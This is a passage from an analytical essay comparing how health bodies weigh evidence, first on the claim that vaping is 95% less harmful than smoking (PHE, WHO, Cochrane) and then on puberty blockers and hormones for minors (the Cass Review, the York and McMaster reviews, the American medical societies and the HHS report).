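A score of 4 suggests 96% less harm, and the figure of 95% does not appear in the paper. The panel explained in a later letter to the *Lancet*, *E-cigarettes are less harmful than smoking* (Nutt, Phillips and colleagues, 2016), that the 95% came from the harms to users alone. This roughly fits the scores. E-cigarettes did almost no harm to others in the model, so nearly all of their 4 points came out of the 67 available for harm to users. Since 4 ÷ 67 is about 6%, that is 94% or 95% less harm, allowing for rounding. The user-only figure is more useful for a smoker, because the scores for harm to others depended on how many people in the world used each product, and few people vaped in 2013.

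### The Lancet's objections and the replies

The panel acknowledged in its paper that it lacked "hard evidence for the harms of most products on most of the criteria" and had no formal rule for choosing its members. On 28 August 2015, nine days after the press release, the *Lancet* editorial *E-cigarettes: Public Health England's evidence-based confusion* complained that neither PHE nor its reviewers had passed on these caveats. It called the panel's paper an "extraordinarily flimsy foundation" for a national health message. *Leading journal questions Public Health England's stance on e-cigarettes* (O'Dowd, 2015) reported the dispute in the BMJ.

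The *Lancet* also objected to the funding. Euroswiss Health had paid for the exercise, and LIAF, an Italian anti-smoking league, had supported it. One panel member, Riccardo Polosa, was LIAF's chief scientific adviser and had worked as a consultant for an e-cigarette distributor. The journal that published the paper had added a note about another member, Karl Fagerström, who had connections with a company linked to British American Tobacco. The *Lancet* editorial described this note as a warning to readers. The note did raise a potential conflict of interest, but the journal's editors wrote it to explain that they had published the paper anyway because the company made products for quitting smoking.

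Nutt and colleagues replied that Euroswiss Health took no money from tobacco or e-cigarette companies and that neither organisation influenced the scoring. Members had to justify their scores in front of the others, so no single person could have skewed the result. This is a reasonable answer to the charge against Polosa, but a weaker one to the concern that the members already agreed with one another before they met. A rule for choosing members might have settled that concern.

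The panel argued that people had bought millions of e-cigarettes since 2006 and that the scarcity of reports of serious harm was itself evidence of safety. That argument works for poisoning or sudden lung injury but not for lung cancer, because cigarettes would also have looked safe if doctors had stopped counting cases after seven years.

The panel also reported that its results hardly changed when it varied the scores and weights. But such a test covers only the values its members found plausible. In the invented example, suppose the vapes' score for disease should have been 20 instead of 5. Their total would rise from 4 to 11.5, and their harm to users would rise from 6% to 18% of the harm from cigarettes. Vaping would still be a great improvement for a smoker, at 82% less harmful, but the headline figure would understate the remaining harm by a factor of three.

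PHE had a better argument than the panel's, based on the chemistry of vapour. In its blog post *E-cigarettes* (September 2015), PHE pointed out that most of the harmful substances in smoke are missing from vapour. Those that remain are mostly at less than 5% of their level in smoke, and often at a hundredth or a thousandth of it. This supports "much less harmful" without relying on the panel. It doesn't quite establish "95% less harmful", because disease does not always fall in proportion to exposure. Very light smokers, for example, still have much of the heavy smoker's extra risk of heart disease. Vapour also contains flavourings that smoke does not, and PHE accepted that some of them might prove harmful over the long term.

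The same post contains a point that most of the news coverage missed. If vaping carried 5% of the risk of smoking, the agency wrote, smokers would gain a great deal by switching, while a non-smoker who took it up would face a "very sizeable increase in risk". PHE also stated that smoking kills one in two lifelong smokers. If deaths fell by the same 95%, the absolute effects would be:

| Per 1,000 people over a lifetime | Deaths from the product | Change |
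|---|---|---|
| Keep smoking | 500 | |
| Vape instead of smoking | 25 | 475 fewer |
| Vape instead of using nothing | 25 | 25 more |

These examples are not forecasts, but they show that a person can accept the 95% estimate and still consider vaping dangerous. Much of the public argument arises because the two sides have different rows of this table in mind.

The 95% figure also applies only to people who switch completely from smoking to vaping. By Public Health England's count, three in five of the 2.6 million adults who vaped in Britain in 2015 were still smoking.

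### From a number to a phrase

McNeill's team continued to review the evidence for the government, and in *Evidence review of e-cigarettes and heated tobacco products 2018* (McNeill, Brose and colleagues, 2018) they kept the 95% figure as a good way to communicate a large difference in risk. According to the local news site About Manchester, their main conclusion was that vaping poses "only a small fraction of the risks of smoking" and that switching completely brings substantial health benefits.

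By then researchers could measure how much of a toxicant users absorbed as well as how much was in the vapour. They used biomarkers, which are substances in blood, urine or saliva that indicate this absorption. Biomarkers improve on vapour chemistry because they reflect how people actually puff, but they measure exposure rather than illness.

The 2021 English review dealt mostly with quitting smoking. The government closed PHE later that year, and the Office for Health Improvement and Disparities, part of the health department, took over the series. McNeill also led the 2022 review, which compared biomarkers in smokers, vapers and people who did neither. Levels of substances linked to cancer, lung disease and heart disease were much lower in vapers than in smokers, but similar to or higher than levels in people who did neither. The reviewers considered the old figure broadly right for the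 short and medium term, but suggested that it might now be better to say that vaping poses a small fraction of the risks of smoking.

That was a sensible retreat, because biomarker evidence isn't precise enough to distinguish a 95% reduction in harm from an 85% reduction. It does show beyond reasonable doubt that vaping is less harmful than smoking, and it makes a large difference in disease very likely.

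A committee of the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine had reached a similar conclusion without using a percentage. Its report, *Public Health Consequences of E-Cigarettes*, came out in January 2018, a few weeks before that year's English review, and graded each finding on a scale from "conclusive" down to "no available evidence". The committee found conclusive evidence that switching completely from smoking to vaping reduces exposure to many toxicants and carcinogens, and substantial evidence, one grade lower, that it improves short-term health. It found no available evidence on whether vaping causes heart attacks or strokes in the long run.

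### WHO's statements

WHO published a Q&A on vaping in January 2020. According to the South China Morning Post, it warned that e-cigarettes harm users and bystanders, can damage a growing fetus and can affect teenagers' brains. In *Tobacco (77) Q5. What are the pros and cons of vaping?* (2023), a member of the health forum HIFA quotes WHO's advice from that time that nobody should promote e-cigarettes for quitting smoking "until adequate evidence is available".

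WHO's tone then became more urgent. In its December 2023 call for action, *Urgent action needed to protect children and prevent the uptake of e-cigarettes*, it counted 34 countries that banned sales, 88 with no minimum age for buyers and 74 with no rules at all. A month later, in its revised question-and-answer page, *Tobacco* (2024), WHO called e-cigarettes harmful and "not safe", but acknowledged that it was too early for a clear answer on long-term effects. It urged countries that allow sales to ban all flavours, limit nicotine and tax the products.

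In November 2025, WHO (2025) set out its position on harm reduction, the idea that people who won't give up a dangerous habit should have a safer version of it. WHO argues that tobacco companies have adopted the phrase to sell more nicotine. It also declines to compare vaping as a whole with smoking, because devices and liquids differ so much and users can alter them. An advocacy brief from its Western Pacific office, *Electronic cigarettes (E-cigarettes)* (2026), repeats WHO's warnings about harm and marketing to children.

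The WHO documents are all policy statements. They describe no search for studies and attach no certainty ratings, so a reader can't tell which sentences are based on trials and which express a fear. Among the English documents, the press release and the blog post are also statements, while McNeill's reviews set out the studies at length. The 95% figure is a panel's judgement that nobody has graded. PHE's verdict and WHO's therefore can't be compared as if two teams had rated the same evidence.

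WHO is also more reluctant to compare vaping with smoking than its own staff have sometimes been. A 2020 brief from its European office, *Electronic Nicotine and Non-Nicotine Delivery Systems*, accepted that adult smokers who are not pregnant might reduce their risks by switching completely and promptly to properly regulated products. Products do vary, as WHO now stresses, but ordinary e-cigarettes don't burn tobacco, which accounts for most of the reduction in risk.

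Part of the trouble is that "vaping" covers several products. WHO discusses an outbreak of lung injury in the United States that had led to 2,807 hospital cases and 68 deaths by February 2020. It quotes American officials, who thought that vitamin E acetate, an additive in cannabis vapes, had played a significant role, but a hurried reader could still attribute the deaths to the nicotine vapes sold in English shops. The English estimates and the trials of quitting smoking concern regulated nicotine products, so the two sides differ here in what they chose to study.

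WHO has a stronger case on people who both vape and smoke. It warns that using both is at least as dangerous as smoking alone, and probably more so. Whether it is more dangerous is debatable, since some people who do both smoke less than before. But a smoker who starts vaping without giving up any cigarettes gains nothing, and the 95% headline did little to make that clear.

### Quitting in trials

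The best evidence on quitting comes from Cochrane, an international non-profit organisation that publishes systematic reviews. It updated its review of e-cigarettes on 26 August 2026, with studies up to January of that year. As Cochrane's *Can electronic cigarettes help people stop smoking* explains, the review covers 80 randomised trials with 29,861 adult smokers and counts people who have stopped smoking for at least six months. CED Clinic's *What the Latest Evidence Shows About Nicotine E-Cigarettes for Smoking Cessation* gives the pooled results:

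| Nicotine e-cigarettes compared with | Relative chance of quitting (plausible range) | Extra quitters per 100 | Certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nicotine patches, gum and similar | 1.61 (1.23–2.12) | about 4 | High |
| E-cigarettes without nicotine | 1.34 (1.05–1.69) | about 2 | Moderate |
| Advice alone or no support | 1.75 (1.39–2.20) | about 4 | Low |

The comparison with patches and gum draws on 11 trials and 4,114 people. About 6 in 100 people quit with those products, compared with nearly 10 in 100 with e-cigarettes (6 × 1.61). The largest relative effect in the table has the lowest certainty, because people in those trials knew whether they had been given an e-cigarette or only advice.

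The plausible range in the top row is about 1 to 7 extra quitters per 100. A panel that considered 2 per 100 the smallest worthwhile gain would have had to downgrade this evidence for imprecision. But smoking kills half of those who never stop, so few people would set the threshold that high, and the high rating looks right.

It applies to a narrower claim than the headlines suggested. Darush Attar-Zadeh, a respiratory pharmacist, told The Pharmaceutical Journal (*Vapes more effective than other smoking cessation methods, Cochrane review finds*, 2026) that the trials do not show vapes to be better than the best nicotine replacement treatment, which combines a patch, a faster-acting product and proper support. Moderate-certainty evidence showed that serious medical problems were about equally common with vapes and nicotine replacement, but few studies followed anyone beyond two years.

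The Cochrane review is not a wholly independent reading of the evidence. Its authors include Hajek, who co-led the 2015 English review, and Hayden McRobbie, who wrote chapters of that review with him. Six members of the team had run trials included in the Cochrane review, although they took no part in decisions about their own. The result doesn't seem to depend on these authors. Removing the eight studies that had tobacco or vaping industry money made no difference to the conclusions. *Electronic cigarettes for smoking cessation: An overview of systematic reviews and evidence and gap map*, published in March 2026, covered 14 reviews and found that all 21 of their pooled comparisons leaned towards nicotine vapes, though many of the reviews shared trials.

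In 2018, the National Academies found only limited evidence that vapes help people quit smoking. There were few good trials then, and the newer verdict differs because the evidence has changed.

The choice of outcome matters as much as the trials. Cochrane counts a person who has switched from cigarettes to vapes as a success. Its earlier summary, *Electronic cigarettes for smoking cessation* (2025), reported that 54% of people who used e-cigarettes to stop smoking were still vaping after six months. If the concern is lung cancer, these people have escaped most of the danger. WHO objects to consumer products "designed to sustain addiction", and by that standard they have only replaced one addictive product with another. More trials could not settle which view is correct.

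### Quitting in whole populations

WHO usually says that e-cigarettes "as consumer products" have not been proven to help people quit smoking "at the population level". The people in Cochrane's trials had joined a study and received a device, often with some advice. Most people who vape bought their device in a shop, and some never meant to quit smoking. WHO can therefore accept every number in the Cochrane review without changing its statement.

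Observational studies disagree about whether vaping helps smokers quit. *Toxicity and Appeal of Flavoured E-Cigarettes and Flavour Ban Outcomes*, a 2026 review, cites two 2021 analyses that pooled such studies and found no link between vaping and quitting. It also cites an English survey in which people who used a vape in their attempt to quit had nearly twice the odds of success. Both results are hard to interpret because smokers who choose vapes may be more heavily addicted than others, which would make vapes look less effective than they are, or more determined to quit, which would make them look more effective.

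In 2015, PHE reported that 65% of smokers who used an e-cigarette with help from a local stop smoking service had quit. This figure calls for caution because English services count a quit four weeks after the quit date, and these smokers had chosen both the e-cigarette and the service. In the trials, which followed people for at least six months, the quit rate was 8 to 10%.

Public Health England also cited the national decline in smoking, which had continued as vaping spread. This is reassuring, but England was also raising tobacco taxes and restricting sales in those years, and nobody can say how fast smoking would have fallen without vapes.

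WHO is right that proof at the population level is missing, but it holds the alternatives to a lower standard. Its 2025 position recommends nicotine replacement as "proven" because national authorities have evaluated it, although trials now show with high certainty that vapes help more people quit smoking. A stricter test for vapes may be justified, because patches are licensed medicines of known strength and have little appeal to teenagers. But those reasons concern side effects on society, and WHO's sentence reads as though it were about whether vapes work.

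### Teenagers

The sharpest disagreement over facts is about young people. PHE announced in 2015 that there was no evidence so far that vaping leads children into smoking, and the 2018 English review again found that the evidence did not support this concern. That same winter, the National Academies found substantial evidence that vaping makes young people more likely to try cigarettes. WHO now writes that good studies "consistently demonstrate" that vaping raises the uptake of smoking nearly threefold, particularly among young people who don't smoke.

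The bodies relied on different kinds of evidence. The studies behind the American and WHO conclusions follow teenagers who have never smoked, and find that those who vape are more likely to have smoked a cigarette by the follow-up. The English reviewers gave more weight to national surveys, which showed that youth smoking fell as vaping spread. It should have risen if vaping led large numbers of children into smoking.

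Neither argument is conclusive. Teenagers who try one forbidden thing tend to try others, so many of those who vaped and then smoked might have smoked anyway. Researchers adjust for differences in temperament and family as well as they can, but the association that remains doesn't justify the word "demonstrate". Falling national smoking rates show that any increase in smoking caused by vaping is smaller than the decrease from other causes, but not that it is zero. The outcomes also differ, because the American committee looked at whether young people ever used a cigarette, which includes teenagers who took one puff and hated it.

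The English reassurance has also weakened over time. In 2015, fewer than 1% of young people in Britain who had never smoked were regular vapers. WHO now estimates that more than 15 million children aged 13 to 15 worldwide use e-cigarettes, and that children of this age are on average nine times as likely as adults to use them. In Britain, the charity Asthma + Lung UK told The Pharmaceutical Journal in August 2026 that vaping among young people was soaring. A debate about whether vaping leads to smoking leaves out the harm to children who become addicted to nicotine but never smoke.

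### Acting without long-term data

Both sides agree that the long-term data are missing, and both have appealed to precaution. In September 2015, Martin McKee and Simon Capewell argued in the BMJ for tighter restrictions on precautionary grounds. One expert replied, in comments collected by the Science Media Centre (2015), that precaution meant leaving the policy alone because smokers were using vapes to quit.

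Public Health England and the World Health Organization disagree because the cautious choice depends on what a person would do instead of vaping. For a child who has never smoked, the alternative is clean air, so unknown risks are a reason to keep vapes away. For a man who has smoked for 30 years and failed to quit with patches, the alternative is probably more cigarettes, whose risks are known and terrible, so waiting 20 years for better data on vaping doesn't seem cautious.

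A government has to set one policy for both of them, so the exact percentage matters. If smoking carries 100 units of risk, then on the 95% estimate a smoker who switches completely removes 95 units and a non-smoker who starts vaping adds 5. It would take 19 new vapers to cancel the gain from one switcher. If vaping carried 30% of the risk of smoking, fewer than three would be enough. A teenager who goes on from vaping to smoking adds the full 100. This rough calculation ignores people who both smoke and vape, but it shows why a government's willingness to tolerate some teenage vaping for the sake of its smokers may depend on whether it trusts the English estimate.

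WHO's best argument is historical. Tobacco companies sold "light" and filtered cigarettes as safer and designed them to do well in machine tests, but smokers kept dying from them. A health agency that endorses the next product the industry sells as safer, based on chemistry and short studies, risks repeating this. WHO also writes for countries that have no rules on vapes and little ability to enforce any, where assurances about regulated products may not apply to the vapes sold there.

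The best argument on the English side is that frightening smokers about vaping also does harm. In surveys by Action on Smoking and Health (ASH), a British charity, the share of people who thought vaping was at least as harmful as smoking rose from 8% in 2013 to 22% in 2015 and 54% by 2026. Almost no researcher on either side believes this, and smokers who do have little reason to switch. WHO is hardly the only cause, but it often calls vapes harmful without comparing them with cigarettes, which probably adds to the confusion. Researchers have run experiments on how conflicting messages about vaping change readers' beliefs.

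### What both could sign, and where they stand now

Stripped of emphasis, a good deal of the two positions is compatible. Going by what they have published, English health officials and WHO could both put their names to these sentences:

- Vaping exposes people to fewer toxic substances than smoking does, but is likely to do more harm than not vaping, as a July 2026 briefing on a Cochrane review puts it in slightly different words.
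- People who don't smoke, and children above all, should not start.
- A smoker who takes up vaping without giving up cigarettes should not expect the benefits of switching.
- Nobody yet knows the effects of vaping for 30 or 40 years.
- In trials, more smokers quit with nicotine vapes than with patches or gum.

WHO might hesitate over the last of these, but it has published nothing that contradicts it.

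The remaining conflict is mostly about what to recommend. Public Health England hoped for a thriving market in vapes, both as consumer goods and as medicines. WHO wants any country that uses vapes to help smokers quit to exhaust other proven methods and to regulate vapes as medicines. *Electronic cigarettes for smoking cessation* (Lindson, Livingstone-Banks and colleagues, 2025), the previous version of the Cochrane review, reported that no country had yet licensed a vape as a medicine. A government that insisted on a licence would for now leave smokers without vapes. WHO also wants to ban all flavours, while British health charities want to curb those that attract children and keep vapes appealing enough for adults to switch.

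England has continued to support vaping as a way to quit smoking since 2015, but has put more weight on keeping children from vaping. The health department no longer leads with the 95% figure. The NHS website, where PHE's old pages now redirect, says that vaping is substantially less harmful than smoking and one of the most effective ways to quit, and advises non-smokers and children not to vape. In 2023 the government announced free vaping kits for up to a million smokers, and in June 2025 it banned the sale of disposable vapes, which teenagers favoured. According to Attar-Zadeh, nicotine vapes are among the more effective options in the evidence considered by NICE, which writes England's clinical guidelines, alongside combined nicotine replacement and the drugs varenicline and cytisine.

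WHO's position has hardened. In its 2025 statement, it tells people who already use any nicotine product to choose proven methods of quitting "rather than consumer products", and makes no exception for smokers who have tried those methods and failed. If a 45-year-old smoker asked about switching to vapes, an AI system that defers to health authorities would have to pass on either WHO's advice or the NHS's, since he could not follow both.

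## Puberty blockers and hormones for minors: the Cass Review and US medical societies

The bodies that disagree about puberty blockers have mostly looked at the same studies and rated them nearly the same. Reviewers in England, Canada, Australia and the United States all call the evidence weak or its certainty low. Yet the National Health Service (NHS) in England does not prescribe blockers for gender dysphoria outside research, while the Endocrine Society, an American association of hormone specialists, suggests them for adolescents who ask for them and meet its criteria.

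### The treatments and the patients

Gender incongruence is a marked and persistent mismatch between a person's experienced gender and the sex recorded at birth. Doctors diagnose gender dysphoria when the mismatch comes with significant distress or makes it hard to function. Puberty blockers are drugs that stop the body from making sex hormones. The Dutch doctors who pioneered their use for dysphoria wanted to keep distress from worsening, give the young person time to explore their gender identity, and prevent changes, such as a deep voice or breasts, that make it harder to pass as the other gender later. Hormones usually follow, often from about age 16. Testosterone or oestrogen brings on many of the changes of the other sex's puberty, some of them permanent. Researchers study whether treatment improves dysphoria, mental health and satisfaction with the body, and whether it harms bones,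 growth, fertility or brain development.

Puberty resumes if a patient stops taking blockers, though nobody knows whether blockers have lasting effects. Delaying treatment also has consequences, because puberty permanently changes the body.

The patients have changed since the early Dutch research. In 2009 the main clinic in England received referrals for 15 adolescents registered female at birth and 24 registered male. In 2016 the numbers were 1,071 and 426. Many of the newer patients have autism, other forms of neurodiversity or mental health problems, and would not have qualified for the original Dutch study, so even a flawless version of that study would be only indirect evidence about them.

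### What the Cass Review concluded

In 2020, NHS England commissioned an independent review, known as the Cass Review, from Hilary Cass, a retired paediatrician. Her final report, *Independent review of gender identity services for children and young people* (2024), calls gender care for minors "an area of remarkably weak evidence" and says that people on all sides exaggerate what the studies show.

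Cass also regards the way blockers came into use in England as a serious departure from how medicine normally adopts a treatment. The English clinic began a study of early blocker treatment in 2011. Its preliminary results in 2015 and 2016 showed no benefit, and the researchers did not formally publish them until 2020. Doctors had been giving blockers in routine care since 2014, to a wider group than the original protocol allowed.

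Cass recommended that the NHS offer puberty blockers only in research. It could still offer hormones from 16, but with extreme caution and a clear reason for not waiting until 18. Her report accepts that transition will be the best outcome for some young people, but adds that clinicians cannot say with any certainty who will go on to have a lasting trans identity.

NHS England stopped routine prescribing of puberty blockers in March 2024, a month before the Cass report came out. The government banned new private prescriptions in May and made the ban indefinite in December. NHS England's *Children and young people's gender services* set out how NHS England would carry out Cass's other recommendations. The Royal College of Psychiatrists welcomed the report in its *Detailed response to The Cass Review's Final Report* (2024). The British Medical Association's council first called for a pause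 in carrying out the recommendations, then took a neutral position while the association did its own evaluation.

### The 103 studies

Cass relied on systematic reviews by a team at the University of York. *Interventions to suppress puberty in adolescents experiencing gender dysphoria or incongruence* (Taylor, Mitchell and colleagues, 2024) covered blockers, and *Masculinising and feminising hormone interventions for adolescents experiencing gender dysphoria or incongruence* (Taylor, Mitchell and colleagues, 2024) covered hormones. The team searched for studies up to April 2022 and scored each one on a modified Newcastle-Ottawa Scale, a checklist for observational research. The scale covers how researchers chose the patients, whether the groups were comparable, and how well researchers measured outcomes and followed patients up. The team rated a study high if it earned more than 75% of the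 available points, moderate if it earned more than 50%, and low otherwise.

| | Blockers | Hormones |
|---|---|---|
| Studies found | 50 | 53 |
| Same patients before and after treatment, no comparison group | 31 | 32 |
| Groups compared at one point in time | 8 | 9 |
| Groups followed over time and compared | 11 | 12 |
| High quality | 1 | 1 |
| Moderate quality | 25 | 33 |
| Low quality, left out of the synthesis | 24 | 19 |

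Only studies that follow two groups over time can show whether treated patients do better than similar untreated ones. The table includes 23 such studies, of which 11 were rated moderate or high. Just one, a hormone study, was rated high, and it measured only side effects.

The reviewers found consistent evidence that blockers suppress puberty. They also found that bone density and growth may suffer during treatment. They had two usable studies on dysphoria, a British one with 44 patients and a Dutch one with 70, and neither found any change. Supporters of blockers can call this a success because dysphoria often intensifies during puberty and here it did not, while sceptics can call it a failure because the patients were no less distressed about their sex than before. Neither interpretation can be checked, because neither study had an untreated group.

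Three studies used questionnaires to measure inward psychological problems, such as anxiety, and outward ones, such as aggression. One found improvement in both, one only in the inward problems, and one in neither.

The most favourable result for blockers came from a study of how well patients coped with daily life. All of them received psychological support, and some also started blockers after six months. Both groups improved at first. The group on blockers kept improving, and at 18 months was coping considerably better than the group still waiting and about as well as adolescents without dysphoria. But the second group was waiting because clinicians did not consider them ready for blockers, so they may have had more problems to begin with. The York team concluded that the effects of blockers on dysphoria, mental health and cognitive development are not yet known.

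The hormone results were more encouraging. Five studies measured mental health, mostly after about a year of treatment, and generally found less depression and anxiety. Two before-and-after studies found less suicidality or self-harm, or less need to treat them. Of two studies that compared treated with untreated adolescents, one found less suicidality among those on hormones and the other found no difference. Taylor and colleagues concluded that hormones may improve mental health in the short term, but drew no firm conclusion about the other outcomes. Most of the studies included adolescents who had also taken blockers, so the effect of hormones alone is hard to isolate. Cass added that the evidence does not show that hormones reduce deaths by suicide.

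The reviewers for the Cass report assessed 103 studies and excluded 43 from the synthesis for low quality. Soon after the report appeared, politicians and campaigners claimed that it had discarded about 100 studies, a figure based on the 101 that were not rated high quality. Full Fact's *It's misleading to say 100 studies were not included* (2024) traced one prominent version of the claim, made in Parliament by the MP Dawn Butler, to a briefing from the charity Stonewall. Butler corrected the record. Another version was that the reviewers had rejected everything except randomised trials, but they found no such trials, and the two studies they rated high quality used other designs.

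The syntheses used 55 of the remaining 60, or 53% of the original 103. The reviewers set aside the other five, all moderate-quality results, three because they mixed patients on blockers with patients on hormones and two because they measured faint sounds made by the inner ear, which have no clinical importance here. The 103 also includes considerable double counting, since 29 of the blocker studies reported on hormones too.

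### The same evidence under GRADE

When a synthesis excludes low-quality studies, readers cannot see whether those studies would have changed the result. Reviewers who use GRADE usually keep such studies and lower the certainty rating instead. A team at McMaster University in Canada took this approach in 2025. Its members included Gordon Guyatt, whose guides to GRADE explain much of the method described earlier. The Society for Evidence-Based Gender Medicine, a group that urges caution about medical transition in young people, funded the work.

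Miroshnychenko, Roldan and colleagues (2025) found that the before-and-after evidence on how blockers affect dysphoria, general functioning, depression and bone density was of very low certainty. Scimex, a science news service, reports in *Major uncertainties remain about impact of treatment for gender-related distress* that the team drew on 10 studies of blockers and 24 of hormones, and could not determine whether the treatments help or harm. York had included 50 blocker studies, but 30 of them measured whether the drugs suppressed puberty, an effect that is not in dispute.

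The evidence started at a low rating because there were no randomised trials, and most of it dropped further because of faults in the studies, such as missing patients and no suitable comparison group. A badly run randomised trial would not have raised the ratings much.

American politicians cited the reviews in support of banning the treatments. In August 2025, Guyatt and several of his co-authors published a statement objecting to this use of their work. They wrote that low-certainty evidence does not by itself make care bad, that patients' wishes should weigh heavily when the evidence is uncertain, and that forbidding doctors to provide the care is "unconscionable". Guyatt and his colleagues therefore agree with Cass about the studies but reject the bans that some governments have based on that view.

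### What the American societies recommend

The Endocrine Society published its current guideline in 2017 and is updating it. The guideline uses GRADE, so readers can compare its recommendations with the ratings of the evidence behind them.

| For adolescents who meet the criteria and ask for treatment | Strength | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Blockers once puberty has begun | Weak ("suggest") | Low |
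| Hormones once a team confirms lasting dysphoria and capacity to consent, usually by 16 | Strong ("recommend") | Low |
| Hormones before 16 where there are compelling reasons | Strong | Very low |

The Endocrine Society rated the evidence as low quality seven years before Cass did, and it stated the values behind its advice on blockers. It gave high priority to psychological well-being and to preventing permanent physical changes the patient does not want, and lower priority to avoiding possible harm from early suppression. A panel with the opposite priorities could have used the same ratings to advise against blockers.

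The weak recommendation for blockers fits GRADE, but the strong recommendations for hormones are harder to defend. GRADE normally allows strong recommendations on such weak evidence only for grave dangers, such as a bleed inside the skull. The society would have to show that waiting is comparably dangerous, and the York reviews did not find good evidence that it is.

The American Academy of Pediatrics (AAP) said in a 2018 policy statement that young people should have access to gender-affirming care suited to their stage of development. The statement is not a graded guideline and gives no certainty ratings. The AAP reaffirmed it in August 2023 and promised a systematic review, which it had not published by May 2025. Reaffirming a policy before reviewing the evidence for it invites criticism, although the AAP said it considered the existing evidence sufficient and wanted the review to give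 doctors more detail.

Supporters of this care cite clinical experience as one reason to act on weak evidence. Doctors who have treated these patients for years report seeing many of them flourish. Their reports deserve some weight, but Cass found that clinicians with long experience in gender clinics had drawn opposite conclusions. Clinics also tend to lose touch with patients who stop treatment, and they can't see how treated patients would have fared without it.

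Supporters also argue that withholding treatment does harm, because a 13-year-old who is refused blockers will go through a puberty that surgery can only partly undo, and may become more depressed and withdrawn. The physical part of this argument needs no trial, because the physical effects of puberty are well known. The psychological part rests largely on studies in which adolescents who wanted hormones and did not get them had worse mental health than those who did. Doctors may have been slower to treat the adolescents who were already the most unwell, which would produce the same pattern.

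A third reason is that many doctors consider randomised trials of these drugs unethical or impossible. Patients would soon know which group they were in from whether their bodies changed. Those not given the drug might leave the trial or get it elsewhere, and any who stayed would undergo changes they were desperate to avoid. These are serious obstacles to an ideal trial, but they do not explain why so few researchers followed up all their patients or recorded what other treatment they were having. An observational study that did such things well would have rated highly on York's scale. In England, Cass's team tried to learn what had become of former patients by linking their records, but the adult gender clinics did not cooperate.

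Defenders add that paediatricians often have to rely on low-certainty evidence, partly because companies test few drugs in children. That is true, and it is a good reason not to treat low certainty alone as decisive. It is weaker support for a particular recommendation, because doctors also decline to use many treatments with weak evidence.

### Critics of Cass and their critics

Doctors and lawyers writing for the Integrity Project at Yale Law School argued in July 2024 that Cass had held this care to a higher standard than the rest of paediatrics. A group that included senior British paediatricians replied in *Archives of Disease in Childhood*, which had published the York reviews. They argued that the Yale document misdescribed the reviewers' methods and was heavily influenced by American court cases.

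A more technical critique, published in 2025, applied ROBIS, a standard tool for detecting bias in systematic reviews, and judged all the York reviews to be at high risk of bias. It objected that the York team had departed from its protocol without explanation, used ambiguous criteria for including studies and searched inadequately. The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS, 2025) also assessed the York reviews, and the appendix to its report lists them among the reviews at low risk of bias. So experts can disagree about the quality of a review as well as the quality of the studies in it.

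Some of the technical criticisms may be justified, but they probably do not affect the main finding. The McMaster team searched separately, used a different scheme, kept the low-quality studies and still rated the evidence as very low certainty. To overturn York's conclusion, critics would need to identify good studies it missed, but the later studies they cite most have no untreated comparison group.

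Other critics accept that certainty is low but say that Cass judged the evidence by uneven standards. They argue that she discounted weak evidence of benefit, gave weight to possible harms that had even weaker evidence, and never assessed the harms of withholding treatment. They also accuse her of ignoring studies of adolescents who wanted treatment and could not get it. That charge is too strong, because Taylor and colleagues included such a study in their synthesis and reported that those who had received hormones were less depressed. The complaint about uneven standards is more persuasive. The USPSTF also accepts weaker evidence of harm than of benefit, but it does so because its patients start out healthy, and the two sides disagree partly about whether an adolescent in great distress about puberty counts as healthy.

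The Cass Review in turn criticised the guidelines that the American societies rely on. The York team appraised guidelines from around the world and could recommend only two, Finland's from 2020 and Sweden's from 2022. It found that the standards of the World Professional Association for Transgender Health (WPATH), which have shaped practice in many countries, were not developed rigorously. Early versions of the WPATH and Endocrine Society guidelines had influenced nearly all the others except the recent Nordic ones, so fewer panels have independently examined the evidence than the number of guidelines suggests.

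The sources that favor caution also overlap. The HHS report draws on the York and McMaster reviews. Each review team did its own search and rating, so the two reviews are more independent of each other than guidelines that borrow recommendations, but they include many of the same studies and are not separate bodies of evidence.

### The American government's report

In January 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that condemned these treatments for minors and told HHS to review the evidence within 90 days. HHS published its report on 1 May. The report found very low certainty evidence of benefit, expressed serious concern about harm, and argued on ethical grounds against giving minors blockers, hormones or surgery.

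HHS sought most of its peer reviews after publishing the report and released them that November. According to HHS's *Supplement to Treatment for Pediatric Gender Dysphoria* (2025), the department invited three medical organisations that had supported this care and criticised the report. The AAP, which had condemned the report within hours of its release, and the Endocrine Society refused to take part. Their refusal is understandable given the order that led to the report, but the published peer reviews therefore lack a detailed response from two of the main organisations that support this care.

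The American Psychiatric Association did submit a review. It complained that the report named only one of its authors, did not explain how it selected studies, and relied on Cass while omitting her conclusion that transition is the best outcome for some. It also said the report did not properly examine the harms of withholding treatment, such as depression and social withdrawal.

HHS answered the complaint about authorship by naming nine contributors. They include three doctors with specialties relevant to the topic or to adolescent mental health, two philosophers, a political scientist at a conservative think tank and a specialist in guideline methods. Five disclosed payments for legal or expert work, speaking or attending a conference related to the subject. The complaint about methods is less convincing, because a separate appendix contains the team's search methods, its bias scores for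 the systematic reviews and a list of the reviews it excluded. The association identified the same gap on the harms of withholding treatment that critics had found in Cass.

Johan Bester, an ethicist at Saint Louis University, reviewed the report much more favourably, calling it "methodologically rigorous". In his summary, the evidence shows no clear benefit from the treatments and raises significant concerns about harm, so doctors cannot ethically justify giving them to minors. He also finds no compelling evidence that psychotherapy relieves gender dysphoria, but considers it acceptable because it helps with distress in general and probably carries little risk. Psychotherapy, which cautious bodies recommend first, therefore also has weak direct evidence behind it. They prefer it because they expect the consequences to be less serious if they are wrong.

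The American Society of Plastic Surgeons has since become somewhat more cautious. In February 2026 it advised its members to delay gender-related surgery on the chest, genitals or face until a patient is at least 19. The American Medical Association agreed that surgery should generally wait until adulthood. In these statements, neither body told doctors to stop prescribing blockers or hormones, which are still the main treatments in dispute. The argument has also continued in the journals. In *New England Journal of Medicine Publishes Column Opposing Puberty Blockers*, a commentary in the conservative magazine *National Review*, Smith (2026) reported that the journal had printed opposing views on the subject in November.

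### Which mistake is worse

Doctors can err by treating a young person who would have been better off without these drugs, or by refusing to treat one who would have been better off with them. Because doctors cannot reliably tell these patients apart in advance, any policy will produce some of both errors.

Suppose that 100 similar adolescents ask for blockers and that each would end up either better or worse off for taking them. Offering the drug does less harm overall than refusing it if

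share who would benefit > harm of a mistaken treatment ÷ (harm of a mistaken treatment + harm of a mistaken refusal)

The share needed depends on how a panel compares the two mistakes:

| A mistaken treatment is | Share who must benefit |
|---|---|
| One-third as bad as a mistaken refusal | More than 25% |
| Equally bad | More than 50% |
| Three times as bad | More than 75% |

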